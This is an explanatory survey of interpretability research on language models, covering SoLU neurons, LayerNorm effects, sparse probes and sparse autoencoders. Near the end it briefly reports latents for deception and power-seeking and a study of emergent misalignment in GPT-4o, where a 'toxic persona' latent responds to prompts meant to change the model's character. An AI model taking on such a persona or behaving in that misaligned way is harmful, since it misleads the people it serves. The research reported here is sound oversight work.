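They started with a one-layer model, where it is easier to check what a neuron does. Apart from normalisation, its neurons only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. Reading a neuron's output vector as token scores, as Geva and colleagues did with GPT-2, therefore shows its full effect on the output.

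One neuron appeared to respond only to base64 text, which often occurs in web addresses. Its output vector raised the scores of random-looking strings of upper- and lower-case letters, and lowered the scores of common English words. The neuron therefore implements the rule that if the current text is base64, the next token probably is too. Other neurons in this model responded to text in capitals, or to a number followed by a comma, as in the middle of "4,500".

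The interpretation of the base64 neuron is better supported than most, because the neuron's effect on the output agrees with the text that activates it. The neuron shows that a feature of unusual text can get its own neuron even in a very small model. Recognising base64 changes the prediction for every token in a long string, which may make up for how rare base64 is. But Elhage and colleagues did not ablate the neuron, so we don't know how much the loss would rise without it.

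The larger models had 16 to 64 layers, and the kind of feature changed from the early layers to the late ones:

| Part of the model | What the neurons tend to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Combine tokens into words, or identify a token by its context | "ing" at the end of "Trending"; "die" in German |
| Middle layers | Respond to more abstract properties | Numbers that count people; clauses that describe music |
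| Late layers | Turn a word back into the tokens needed to write it | "st" followed by "rag", as in "stragglers" |

The early neurons make up for the arbitrary way text is split into tokens. "Trending" arrives as two tokens, "Trend" and "ing", and one neuron responds to "ing" only when it follows "Trend". Other neurons distinguish between uses of the same token. Elhage and colleagues found three that respond to "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. None responds to the word in the other two languages or in English. Separate neurons respond to the character "<" in Python code, in web pages and in online chat logs.

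SoLU seems to have helped most in these early layers. The same researchers had made almost no progress in understanding early MLP neurons in ordinary models, despite considerable effort, but they could easily understand many of the early neurons in SoLU models.

The middle layers contain a much greater variety of features. One neuron responds to numbers, written as digits or words, but only if they count people. Another seems to help the model read the columns of plain-text tables. Elhage and colleagues also found neurons for famous people and geographic regions, similar to those other researchers had found in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If such different models develop similar neurons, the features are less likely to be accidents of one training run.

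In the late layers, neurons do roughly the opposite of those in the early ones. To write "stragglers", the model has to produce "st", "rag" and "glers" in turn. A neuron in the last layer responds to "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next. Another responds to "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps to spell "nappies". In effect, each of these neurons adds a word to the model's output vocabulary that the model can use only when it fits the earlier text.

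Elhage and colleagues also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes seems to split into several narrower ones in a larger model. For example, a small model might have a neuron for hexadecimal, a way of writing numbers with sixteen different digits, while a larger one has separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Similarly, a neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context can split into neurons for particular words, such as "die".

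Splitting fits the capacity argument from the toy models, because a larger model has room for narrower features to get their own neurons. It also makes a model's features harder to count. We could count "German token that looks English" as one feature or as a separate feature for each word, and the answer seems to depend partly on how many neurons are available. Elhage and colleagues report several cases of splitting, but it isn't clear how common it is.

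These neurons represent a selection of the features that SoLU made easy to see. The features are strong enough to dominate their neurons' top examples and familiar enough for a person to name. Some clearly affect the output, but none of these observations measures how much they affect the model's loss.

### From neurons to graphs

Looking through examples by hand is too slow for a whole model. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automated the process and tested it on a SoLU model with six MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. They chose SoLU because they expected its neurons to be more monosemantic. Their method turns each neuron's top examples into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context it needs to activate. The graph can predict the neuron's activations on new text, which let them measure how well it describes the neuron.

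The method starts with the token on which the neuron is most active in each passage. It keeps only the shortest stretch of preceding text that still produces at least half of the neuron's original activation on that token. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a meaningless filler to find which ones matter. A second language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for the important tokens, and the method keeps those that still produce at least half of the activation. Finally, it combines the resulting sequences into one graph.

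Foote and colleagues used ten of each neuron's 20 top examples to build the graph and the other ten to test it. They counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above half of its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two. For comparison, they also predicted activations without using context, from a list of each token in the ten examples used to build the graph and the neuron's highest activation on it.

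| Layer | Precision of graphs | Recall of graphs | F1 of graphs | F1 of token list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs did better than the token list in every layer, so context matters. But they became less accurate with depth, and in the last two layers more than 60% of their predicted firings were wrong. Foote and colleagues explain that early neurons often respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones respond to more abstract concepts that many different words can express. One neuron in the fifth layer depended on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on the token "idae", which could be some distance away. "Idae" ends scientific names such as "Gekkonidae" (geckos).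 Ten examples can't cover many variations of a pattern like that.

A low score therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because the neuron may represent one abstract feature that a graph of exact tokens can't describe. *Softmax Linear Units* offers a similar explanation for the weak result in the 64-layer model.

Foote and colleagues built graphs for all the neurons in about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, then searched for graphs in which the same token appeared both as a trigger and as context. They found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences. It is active on many unrelated tokens if they belong to a sequence that has already occurred. A person who saw only the tokens might call this neuron polysemantic, although a single rule explains its behaviour.

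Other SoLU neurons seem to be polysemantic even in their strongest activations. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, which matched a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and the English words "a fun, over the top". SoLU makes polysemantic neurons less common but doesn't eliminate them.

The search also found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs overlapped by more than 90%. In one pair the graphs were identical, although one neuron was in the second layer and the other in the fifth. Foote and colleagues suggest that superposition may spread a feature over several neurons. Another possible cause is dropout, a training method that switches neurons off at random, which might lead a model to keep copies of important features. In either case, ablating only one neuron of a pair could make the shared feature seem less important than it is.

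*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the method for failing on complex neurons in later layers and for working only on SoLU models, which are uncommon. The first criticism is consistent with the scores above. The second is too strong, because Foote and colleagues say the method also applies to models with ordinary activation functions. They do expect the graphs to capture less of what those neurons do.

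The scores also cover only part of each neuron's activity. Both the graphs and the test came from a neuron's top 20 passages, and any activation below half of the maximum counted as no activation. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same method, lists the exclusion of weaker activations among the method's limitations. A graph with a perfect score could still leave out everything the neuron does at a tenth of its maximum activation.

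## What SoLU hides: features spread over many weak activations

It isn't safe to ignore a neuron's weak activations in SoLU models, because the LayerNorm that Elhage and colleagues placed after SoLU can make them large again before the layer produces its output. Anyone who studies the neurons before this LayerNorm may see activations much smaller than the ones the model uses.

### How LayerNorm cancels the softmax

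The softmax shares in SoLU all have the same denominator, Z = exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ), so

SoLU(x) = (1/Z) · (x · exp(x))

where x · exp(x) multiplies each component by its own exponential. Multiplying a vector v by a positive number c also multiplies its mean μ and standard deviation σ by c, so c cancels in the LayerNorm:

LN(cv) = (cv − cμ) / (cσ) = (v − μ) / σ = LN(v)

Since 1/Z is such a number,

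LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The softmax denominator makes neurons compete in SoLU, but it has no effect after the LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model trained with x · exp(x) instead of SoLU would be identical, except for the activations just before the LayerNorm.

Two inputs to a layer of four neurons show what this does to a feature on one neuron and to a feature spread over all four:

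| Step | One neuron | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
| Length after SoLU | 3.79 | 0.63 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2 | 2 |

The first input is twice as long as the second. After SoLU, the first is six times as long, so the spread-out feature looks negligible. After LayerNorm, the two inputs are the same length, and the spread-out feature is exactly what it was before SoLU.

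The identity ignores the small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance, which could matter in a wide layer. Suppose half of 3,072 neurons have an input of 1 and the other half have an input of −1. SoLU's outputs are then about 0.0006 and −0.0001, with a variance of about 0.0000001. A common choice for the constant is 0.00001, about a hundred times the variance. LayerNorm would then restore the pattern to only about a tenth of its full length. A model could avoid this by learning larger inputs.

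In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues also split each layer's neurons into groups on separate processors and applied the softmax and LayerNorm within each group. The identity then holds for each group separately. In informal tests, the split made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability.

### What a hundred weak neurons can do

If a neuron has an output vector of length 1 and reaches an activation of 10 on its main feature, it moves the residual stream by 10. A hundred neurons with activations of 0.1 move it just as far if their output vectors all have length 1 and point the same way, because 100 × 0.1 = 10. Suppose each of these hundred neurons can also reach 10 on a main feature of its own. Its top examples will then all show that main feature, because the shared feature brings the neuron to only 1% of its maximum, far below its activation on any passage an evaluator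 would read.

The neurons' small contributions add up to a large effect only if their output vectors point in similar directions and they are active on the same tokens. If the directions were unrelated, the combined effect would have a length of about 1 instead of 10. If the neurons were active on different tokens, each would add only 0.1 at a time.

LayerNorm can make the shared feature even stronger. The activation vectors in this example have lengths of 10 and 1, but in a layer of 3,072 neurons with nothing else active, LayerNorm rescales both to a length of about 55. The single neuron then has an activation of about 55 and each of the hundred has about 5.5, so the hundred together move the residual stream nearly ten times as far as the single neuron.

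### Two tiers of features

How much LayerNorm enlarges a weak activation depends on the rest of the layer. A strongly active neuron makes σ large, and dividing by a large σ keeps the weak activations small. If we add a fifth neuron with input 0 to the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), the pattern's high and low values differ by 2.12 after SoLU and LayerNorm. If the fifth neuron's input is 4, they differ by only 0.04. So neurons still compete, but through the LayerNorm. This may be why the model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models for interpretability.

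Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models may therefore have two tiers of features. Neuron-aligned features dominate the layer whenever they are present. Spread-out features have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present, because LayerNorm enlarges them only in that case.

To check this, the researchers collected passages at many levels of activation, not just the highest, and compared them before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more passages didn't fit the apparent feature after the LayerNorm than before it, especially where the neuron was only slightly active.

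One of the researchers then looked more closely at a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm. The sorting was informal, and he knew which side of the LayerNorm each example came from, so his expectations could have influenced it, but Elhage and colleagues thought the difference was too striking for bias to explain.

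Even if the difference is real, it may not show that the model uses spread-out features. When no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm enlarges whatever is left, whether it is a meaningful pattern or noise. Either would produce unrelated examples at low activation levels. The experiment shows that weak, unrelated activations are enlarged before the next step of computation. To show that they carry features, someone would have to find out what they represent together, or measure how much the loss rises without them.

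### Why performance recovered

Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU a net gain, because it let them understand many more features than before. But they suspect that many spread-out features are essential to the loss and harder to study than in an ordinary model. They also worry that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations might believe they understood every feature. SoLU seems better than an ordinary activation function for learning what kinds of features models have, but it could be worse for showing that a model *lacks* some feature, because seeing a layer full of clean neurons can make researchers overconfident.

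Later researchers describe the problem with less hedging. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) writes that SoLU in effect pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from their work on ordinary models that attempts to remove superposition probably either hide it or make models uncompetitive. Both views are plausible, but the direct evidence from SoLU models is still mostly the informal comparison above and the effect of the LayerNorm on performance.

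Elhage and colleagues take the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because it came after the LayerNorm let the model use spread-out features again. But performance may have recovered only because the LayerNorm made training easier, as they originally intended.

There is good evidence that a LayerNorm in this position helps ordinary models too. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) added one after the activation function in GeLU models, along with three other changes. With 125 million parameters, the full design reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 15.88, compared with 16.37 for the ordinary model. Removing only this LayerNorm raised the full design's perplexity to 16.14. The paper's explanation is that early layers in ordinary transformers receive much larger training signals than later ones, and that the added operations reduce this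 difference. GeLU has no softmax for a LayerNorm to cancel, so the benefit must come from something else.

However, the benefit looks too small to explain the recovery in SoLU models. The change from 15.88 to 16.14 is about 0.016 in loss. In Elhage and colleagues' models, a 5% difference in effective size corresponds to about 0.01 in loss, so SoLU's original penalty of 30% to 50% in effective size is roughly 0.07 to 0.14. But SoLU models may gain more from a LayerNorm than GeLU models do, because SoLU activations can be tiny and vary in scale from token to token. The comparison is also rough, since the two groups used different models and data. Easier training and restored features could both have contributed, and we can't tell from these numbers how much each did.

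Removing the LayerNorm after training could help to separate the two. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports removing every LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model through further training, which raised GPT-2 XL's loss by only 0.03. Those were GPT-2's ordinary LayerNorms, not the extra one that follows SoLU. In a SoLU model, researchers could replace that extra LayerNorm with multiplication by a fixed number, which would keep the average scale of the activations but couldn't enlarge weak patterns on some tokens and not others. If a little further training restored the original loss, the LayerNorm had probably been useful mainly during training. If the loss stayed high, especially on tokens with no strongly active neuron, the model had probably been relying on restored weak activations. The further training would have to be brief, since a longer run might teach the model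 to represent the same features in some other way.

### A first search for hidden features

In *Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda asked whether anyone could find evidence that SoLU models smear features over many dimensions and let LayerNorm scale them up. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) worked on this problem at a hackathon and reported their results in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They used a one-layer SoLU model, in which the MLP neurons can affect the output only directly.

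For each token, they took the 10% of activations that were smallest before the LayerNorm, ablated the same neurons after it and measured the change in loss. A cluster of weak activations with large effects would have supported the hypothesis, but they found none, even when they repeated the experiment with all the activations. They also looked for tokens on which the MLP layer mattered but no neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm didn't enlarge the activations more on those tokens than on others.

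Bagiński and colleagues found no compelling evidence of smearing and consider the question unresolved. They used a small set of prompts written by ChatGPT and warn that they did not check their results carefully. Their test could also miss smeared features. They plotted activations against changes in loss, which suggests that they ablated neurons one at a time. If so, in the example of the hundred neurons, each point on the plot would show only 1% of the feature's effect.

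### Weak activations, alone and together

A better search could start by sampling passages at every level of a neuron's activation, as Elhage and colleagues did. This requires many passages, because examples of a neuron's main feature can far outnumber examples of its others. For each neuron in the smallest GPT-2 model, Foote collected up to 100 passages that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. For one neuron, passages showing its main behaviour outnumbered those showing a second one by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a random sample of twenty passages would miss the second behaviour about two times out of three.

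To separate the behaviours, Foote multiplied each of the neuron's inputs by its weight for each passage. The sum of these products determines the neuron's activation, so passages with similar lists of products activate it for similar reasons. He then grouped the passages automatically by this similarity. The same grouping could be useful at much lower activation levels, where the passages would look unrelated to a person.

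Sampling one neuron's activations can show that the weak ones represent a mix of features, but not which other neurons are active at the same time. To learn whether weak activations matter together, researchers have to ablate many of them at once. In a SoLU model, they should ablate them after the LayerNorm, because removing activations before it would change σ, the standard deviation it divides by, and so rescale all the others.

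Finding which neurons in a group matter is harder. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies small groups of neurons behind particular behaviours, such as nine neurons in seven layers for the plural "-s" and seven neurons in four layers for copying earlier text. For each group, the researchers tried every subset on 100 prompts, keeping only that subset and some always-on neurons, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The number of subsets grows from 512 for nine neurons to about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so nobody could test a widely spread feature this way. The groups also span several layers, so a search within one layer would find only part of each.

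### Probes limited to k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. They started with a feature they could label and asked how many neurons it takes to detect it. Their tool was a k-sparse probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted neuron activations:

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

At most k of the weights w can be nonzero. The probe predicts that the feature is present if the score is high enough. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to detect the feature. If the probe works well only with a large k, the feature may be spread over many neurons.

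Choosing the neurons is the hard part because there are too many combinations to try them all. The fastest method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature, and keeps the top k. Another trains a probe on many neurons, discards the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeats. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods on more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which are ordinary GeLU models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

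With the fastest method, the average F1 score in the best layer was 0.83 for one neuron and 0.89 for eight. So for these features, one well-chosen neuron provides most of the information that eight can. But one random neuron scored 0.57 and eight scored 0.76, which suggests that many neurons contain weaker information about the same features.

Gurnee and colleagues probed the early layers for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. They found many single neurons that seemed to detect one compound almost perfectly, but in a wider range of text these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", and each also responded to other phrases, possibly more strongly. These other phrases differed between the neurons, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost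 perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

One early-layer neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases. Its top examples would not have revealed this, because 16 of the top 20 that the researchers found in 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Compound words are especially suited to superposition because a token can complete only one two-word phrase at a time. Features for different phrases therefore never occur together, which is when sharing a neuron caused errors in the toy models. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which they would expect if those layers use superposition more than later ones. They call this evidence suggestive because other causes could produce the same pattern.

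In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons appeared to detect the general context of a text, such as French, Go code or US patent documents. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. One explanation is that other neurons in the larger model also represent French. A probe with k = 1 wouldn't reveal them because it uses only the best neuron, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that probes may leave out important neurons that duplicate each other. Probing can therefore make a feature look neuron-aligned when much of its effect is spread across other neurons.

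Gurnee and colleagues also compared true and false factual statements, hoping to find a neuron for falsehood. Probes that used only a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until they used about 1,024, when it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers think the probe had picked up signs of confusion at an unexpected ending rather than a representation of falsehood. Still, someone who examined only single neurons would probably have missed this information, although it was present in the layer.

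A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature because the model has separate neurons for the feature's parts, rather than because the feature is spread over many weak activations. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to particular sports, to a person's gender and to whether the person is alive. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons, even if each of them represents one clear feature. If a broad feature such as "athlete" is divided among neurons for different sports, usually only one of them is active for each person, which makes this case easier to recognise. When several parts have to be present at once, their neurons are active together, as they would be for a spread-out feature.

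Gurnee and colleagues suggest using sparse probes, rather than human judgments of neurons, to test whether changes to a model's architecture reduce superposition. Running the probes on matching SoLU and GeLU models could show whether features without their own neuron become more spread out under SoLU. But each probe needs labelled examples, so the test would cover only features someone had already thought to look for.

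## Sparse autoencoders: extracting features after training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, unlike a sparse probe, which can test only for features that someone has already labelled. It uses billions of activation vectors from a trained model to learn a set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild each vector. If a layer represents many features as overlapping directions and only a few features are present at once, the learned directions should resemble the features. A direction can also involve any number of neurons, so an SAE could find features spread across so many neurons that nobody would notice them by reading one neuron at a time.

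### Encoder, decoder and penalty

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic used an SAE with two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f with one number per latent, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

A latent is one unit of the SAE, and there are usually many more latents than neurons. Each row of Wₑ detects one latent, and dᵢ is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. The biases bₑ and b_d are constants learned in training. Training minimises the average of

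L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation, so a latent stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. Each dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

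A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents for each vector and sets the others to zero. It has no sparsity penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error.

Stronger algorithms for this problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover features the model can't access. An SAE's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is. The SAE doesn't receive the model's output during training, so if removing a latent changes that output in a way that fits the latent's label, the change is separate evidence for the label.

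### Three latents for two neurons

The triangle of three features on two neurons is small enough to run through an SAE by hand. The feature directions were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has learned these directions for both its encoder and decoder, with all biases at zero and λ = 0.1.

| Features present | Neurons x | Latents f | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Penalty |
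|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First at 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| First at 1, second at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| First at 1, second at 0.2 | (0.9, 0.17) | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.03 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the ReLU removes the false readings, as before. In the third row, the second feature is present but weak. It adds 0.2 to its latent's reading, the overlap with the first feature subtracts 0.5, and the ReLU turns the resulting −0.3 into zero. The weak feature is therefore missing from the list of latents, but the error is only 0.03.

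One side effect of the penalty is that training makes activations slightly too small. In the first row, lowering the active latent from 1 to 0.95 would cut the total loss from 0.1 to 0.0975. The penalty also favours latents that represent combinations of features. Rebuilding (0.5, 0.87) exactly from the first two latents requires an activation of 1 on each, which gives a penalty of 0.2. With a fourth latent pointing in that direction, the penalty would be 0.1.

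In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the larger SAEs had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics. Bricken and colleagues thought the sparsity penalty might be partly responsible, but they also suspected that the model really does represent such combinations. A model that only added a prediction for "the" to a prediction for physics text would predict the nouns that follow "the" in physics less precisely than one that represented the combination.

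Real SAEs learn separate encoder and decoder directions for each latent. In Neel Nanda's replication of the study, the two directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. The encoder has to detect a feature among similar ones, while the decoder adds it back. Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder directions of similar latents tilt away from each other, which reduces false readings.

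### 512 neurons against 4,096 latents

Bricken and colleagues turned to SAEs after concluding that sparse architectures could not make a language model fully monosemantic. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents, from which they excluded 460 that were never or almost never active.

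To compare latents with neurons, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored both without knowing which was which. The earlier test of SoLU neurons had used only the text that activated them most strongly. To avoid repeating that mistake, the researchers divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into eleven equal intervals and sampled text from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Each score, out of 14, combined his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the unit made more likely.

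The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

This gap is much larger than the one between SoLU and ordinary neurons, and it comes from a better test. But it depends on one person's judgment of a very small model. If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, a layer with 512 neurons should be among the worst cases, and neurons in larger models might score better.

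Latents also scored higher than neurons in an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples of its activity, then used the explanation to predict whether the unit promoted a given token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared whole distributions of activations in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38% of these units appeared in all four lists in the original model, compared with about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how distinct a unit's activations are for different categories. The average score was 0.34 in the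 original model, 0.54 in the SAE with 16,000 latents, and 0.60 in an SAE with 65,000.

These figures probably make SAEs look a little better than they are. The original model's units were components of a hidden state vector, and features have less reason to line up with single components there than in an MLP layer. The score also gives a perfect 1 to any unit active for only one category, which is easier for a latent that is rarely active. Still, 18% is a lot of sharing for units that are each supposed to have one meaning.

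An SAE might also find patterns in the text that the model has not learned to use. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and they could not interpret most of the others. The richer latents found in the trained model therefore depend on what that model learned.

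The remaining question was how much of the layer's work the latents capture. The researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the loss, then compared it with the loss when they ablated the whole MLP layer:

share recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss without the layer − normal loss)

The SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss increase caused by removing the layer, and the one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. If the normal loss were 3 and the loss without the layer were 4, recovering 79% would mean a loss of 3.21 with the reconstruction. Rare features barely affect these averages, and Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to require many more latents.

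### One latent from weak to strong

A label based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly may not fit its weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues tested this on a latent for Arabic script, a convenient case because a program can recognise the script from its character codes without hand-labelled text.

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5.

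Of the latent's weakest activations, 25% occur on Arabic text. That is nearly 200 times Arabic's share of the training text, so even these activations are evidence of Arabic. But the rest occur on other text, so a detector for Arabic script based on this latent would need a threshold well above zero. These false positives contribute little to the latent's total activation summed over all tokens, most of which falls on Arabic text.

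Other latents follow the same pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel study, describes a latent that activates mostly on apostrophes. Its stronger activations fall on apostrophes more consistently than its weaker ones.

Some of a latent's apparent mistakes are errors in the program used to test it. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, the program accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the passages on which the program and the latent disagreed, and found that the latent had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. The program missed one of these DNA sequences because spaces separated the letters into groups of three.

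To see what the Arabic latent does, the researchers ablated it by subtracting its contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the neurons' activations on every token and running the rest of the model as usual. The model then gave lower probabilities to Arabic tokens. The effect was weaker but in the same direction in passages where the latent was about half as active. Those activations are far from the bottom of the range, so the examples don't establish whether the latent does anything useful on tokens where it is barely active.

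The latent is also a clear example of a feature that studying individual neurons would miss. Its direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. The researchers searched the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons and found only one passage in Arabic script. Yet an SAE trained on a second copy of the transformer, trained from different random weights, produced a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

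Most latents seem to be spread out in this way. In Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, about 4% of latents had a direction that one neuron could account for, and another 4% took two to ten neurons. The other 92% involved many neurons.

One of the SoLU models had a neuron for base64 text. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE to find a base64 latent in their ReLU model, but the closest neuron had a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also responded to code and parts of web addresses. So the same feature can be represented by one neuron in one model and spread over many in another.

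### From one layer to a production model

*Towards Monosemanticity* left open whether the method would work on a model that people used. Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream at that point contains the combined output of all earlier layers, so a single latent can draw on neurons from many of them. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

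The best-known latent activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent activates on many kinds of programming error, from misspelt variable names to division by zero. Increasing its activation made the model report an error in correct code.

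Few of these latents could have been found by looking at single neurons. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Latents were also more specific in the larger SAEs, much as neurons were in larger SoLU models. For example, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

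Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well about a thousand activations of each of four latents fitted that latent's label. Strong activations fitted very well and weak ones less so. For example, the Golden Gate latent was weakly active on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The researchers suggest that an activation's strength might reflect how confident the model is, or how central an example is to the concept. They also suggest that the SAE might have failed to separate related features, or that features that overlap inside the model might interfere with each other.

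The weakest activations were not a major concern, because rounding small activations down to zero made latents more specific without substantially increasing the reconstruction error. Rounding removes many weak activations at once, so it gives better evidence than testing one latent at a time. But the reconstruction error only measures how closely the SAE copies the activation vector, and a small change to that vector could still affect the model's predictions.

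Some latents responded to deception, flattery, security flaws in code or attempts to gain power. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these latents, since a model can represent lying without telling lies.

A year later, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE to investigate how training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. The researchers switched on latents in the original model, before this training, to see which ones would push it towards such behaviour. The most effective was latent 10, which they named the "toxic persona" latent. In the pretraining text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In real conversations, it was strongly active on prompts meant to change the character the model was playing.

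SAEs have since become available for many more models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released SAEs for every size of its Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Producing them required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

### Which latents are important

Nobody can read 34 million latents, so researchers have to decide which to look at. They can rank the latents by strength, frequency or effect on the output.

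Strength and frequency are easy to measure because they need only the activations. Frequency also matters before ranking, because it largely determines which features get a latent. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE had a 50% chance of containing a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million latents in use, that frequency was slightly under one occurrence per 12 million tokens.

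The most direct way to measure an effect on the output is to ablate each latent and run the model again, but this takes one run per latent. Attribution is a cheaper estimate:

attributionᵢ = fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the change in some output score for a small change in each component of the activation vector. A single backward pass through the model provides g for every latent. Suppose one latent has an activation of 20, and each unit of its direction raises the score by 0.01. Its attribution is 0.2. Another latent has an activation of only 2, but each unit raises the score by 0.5, so its attribution is 1, five times as large.

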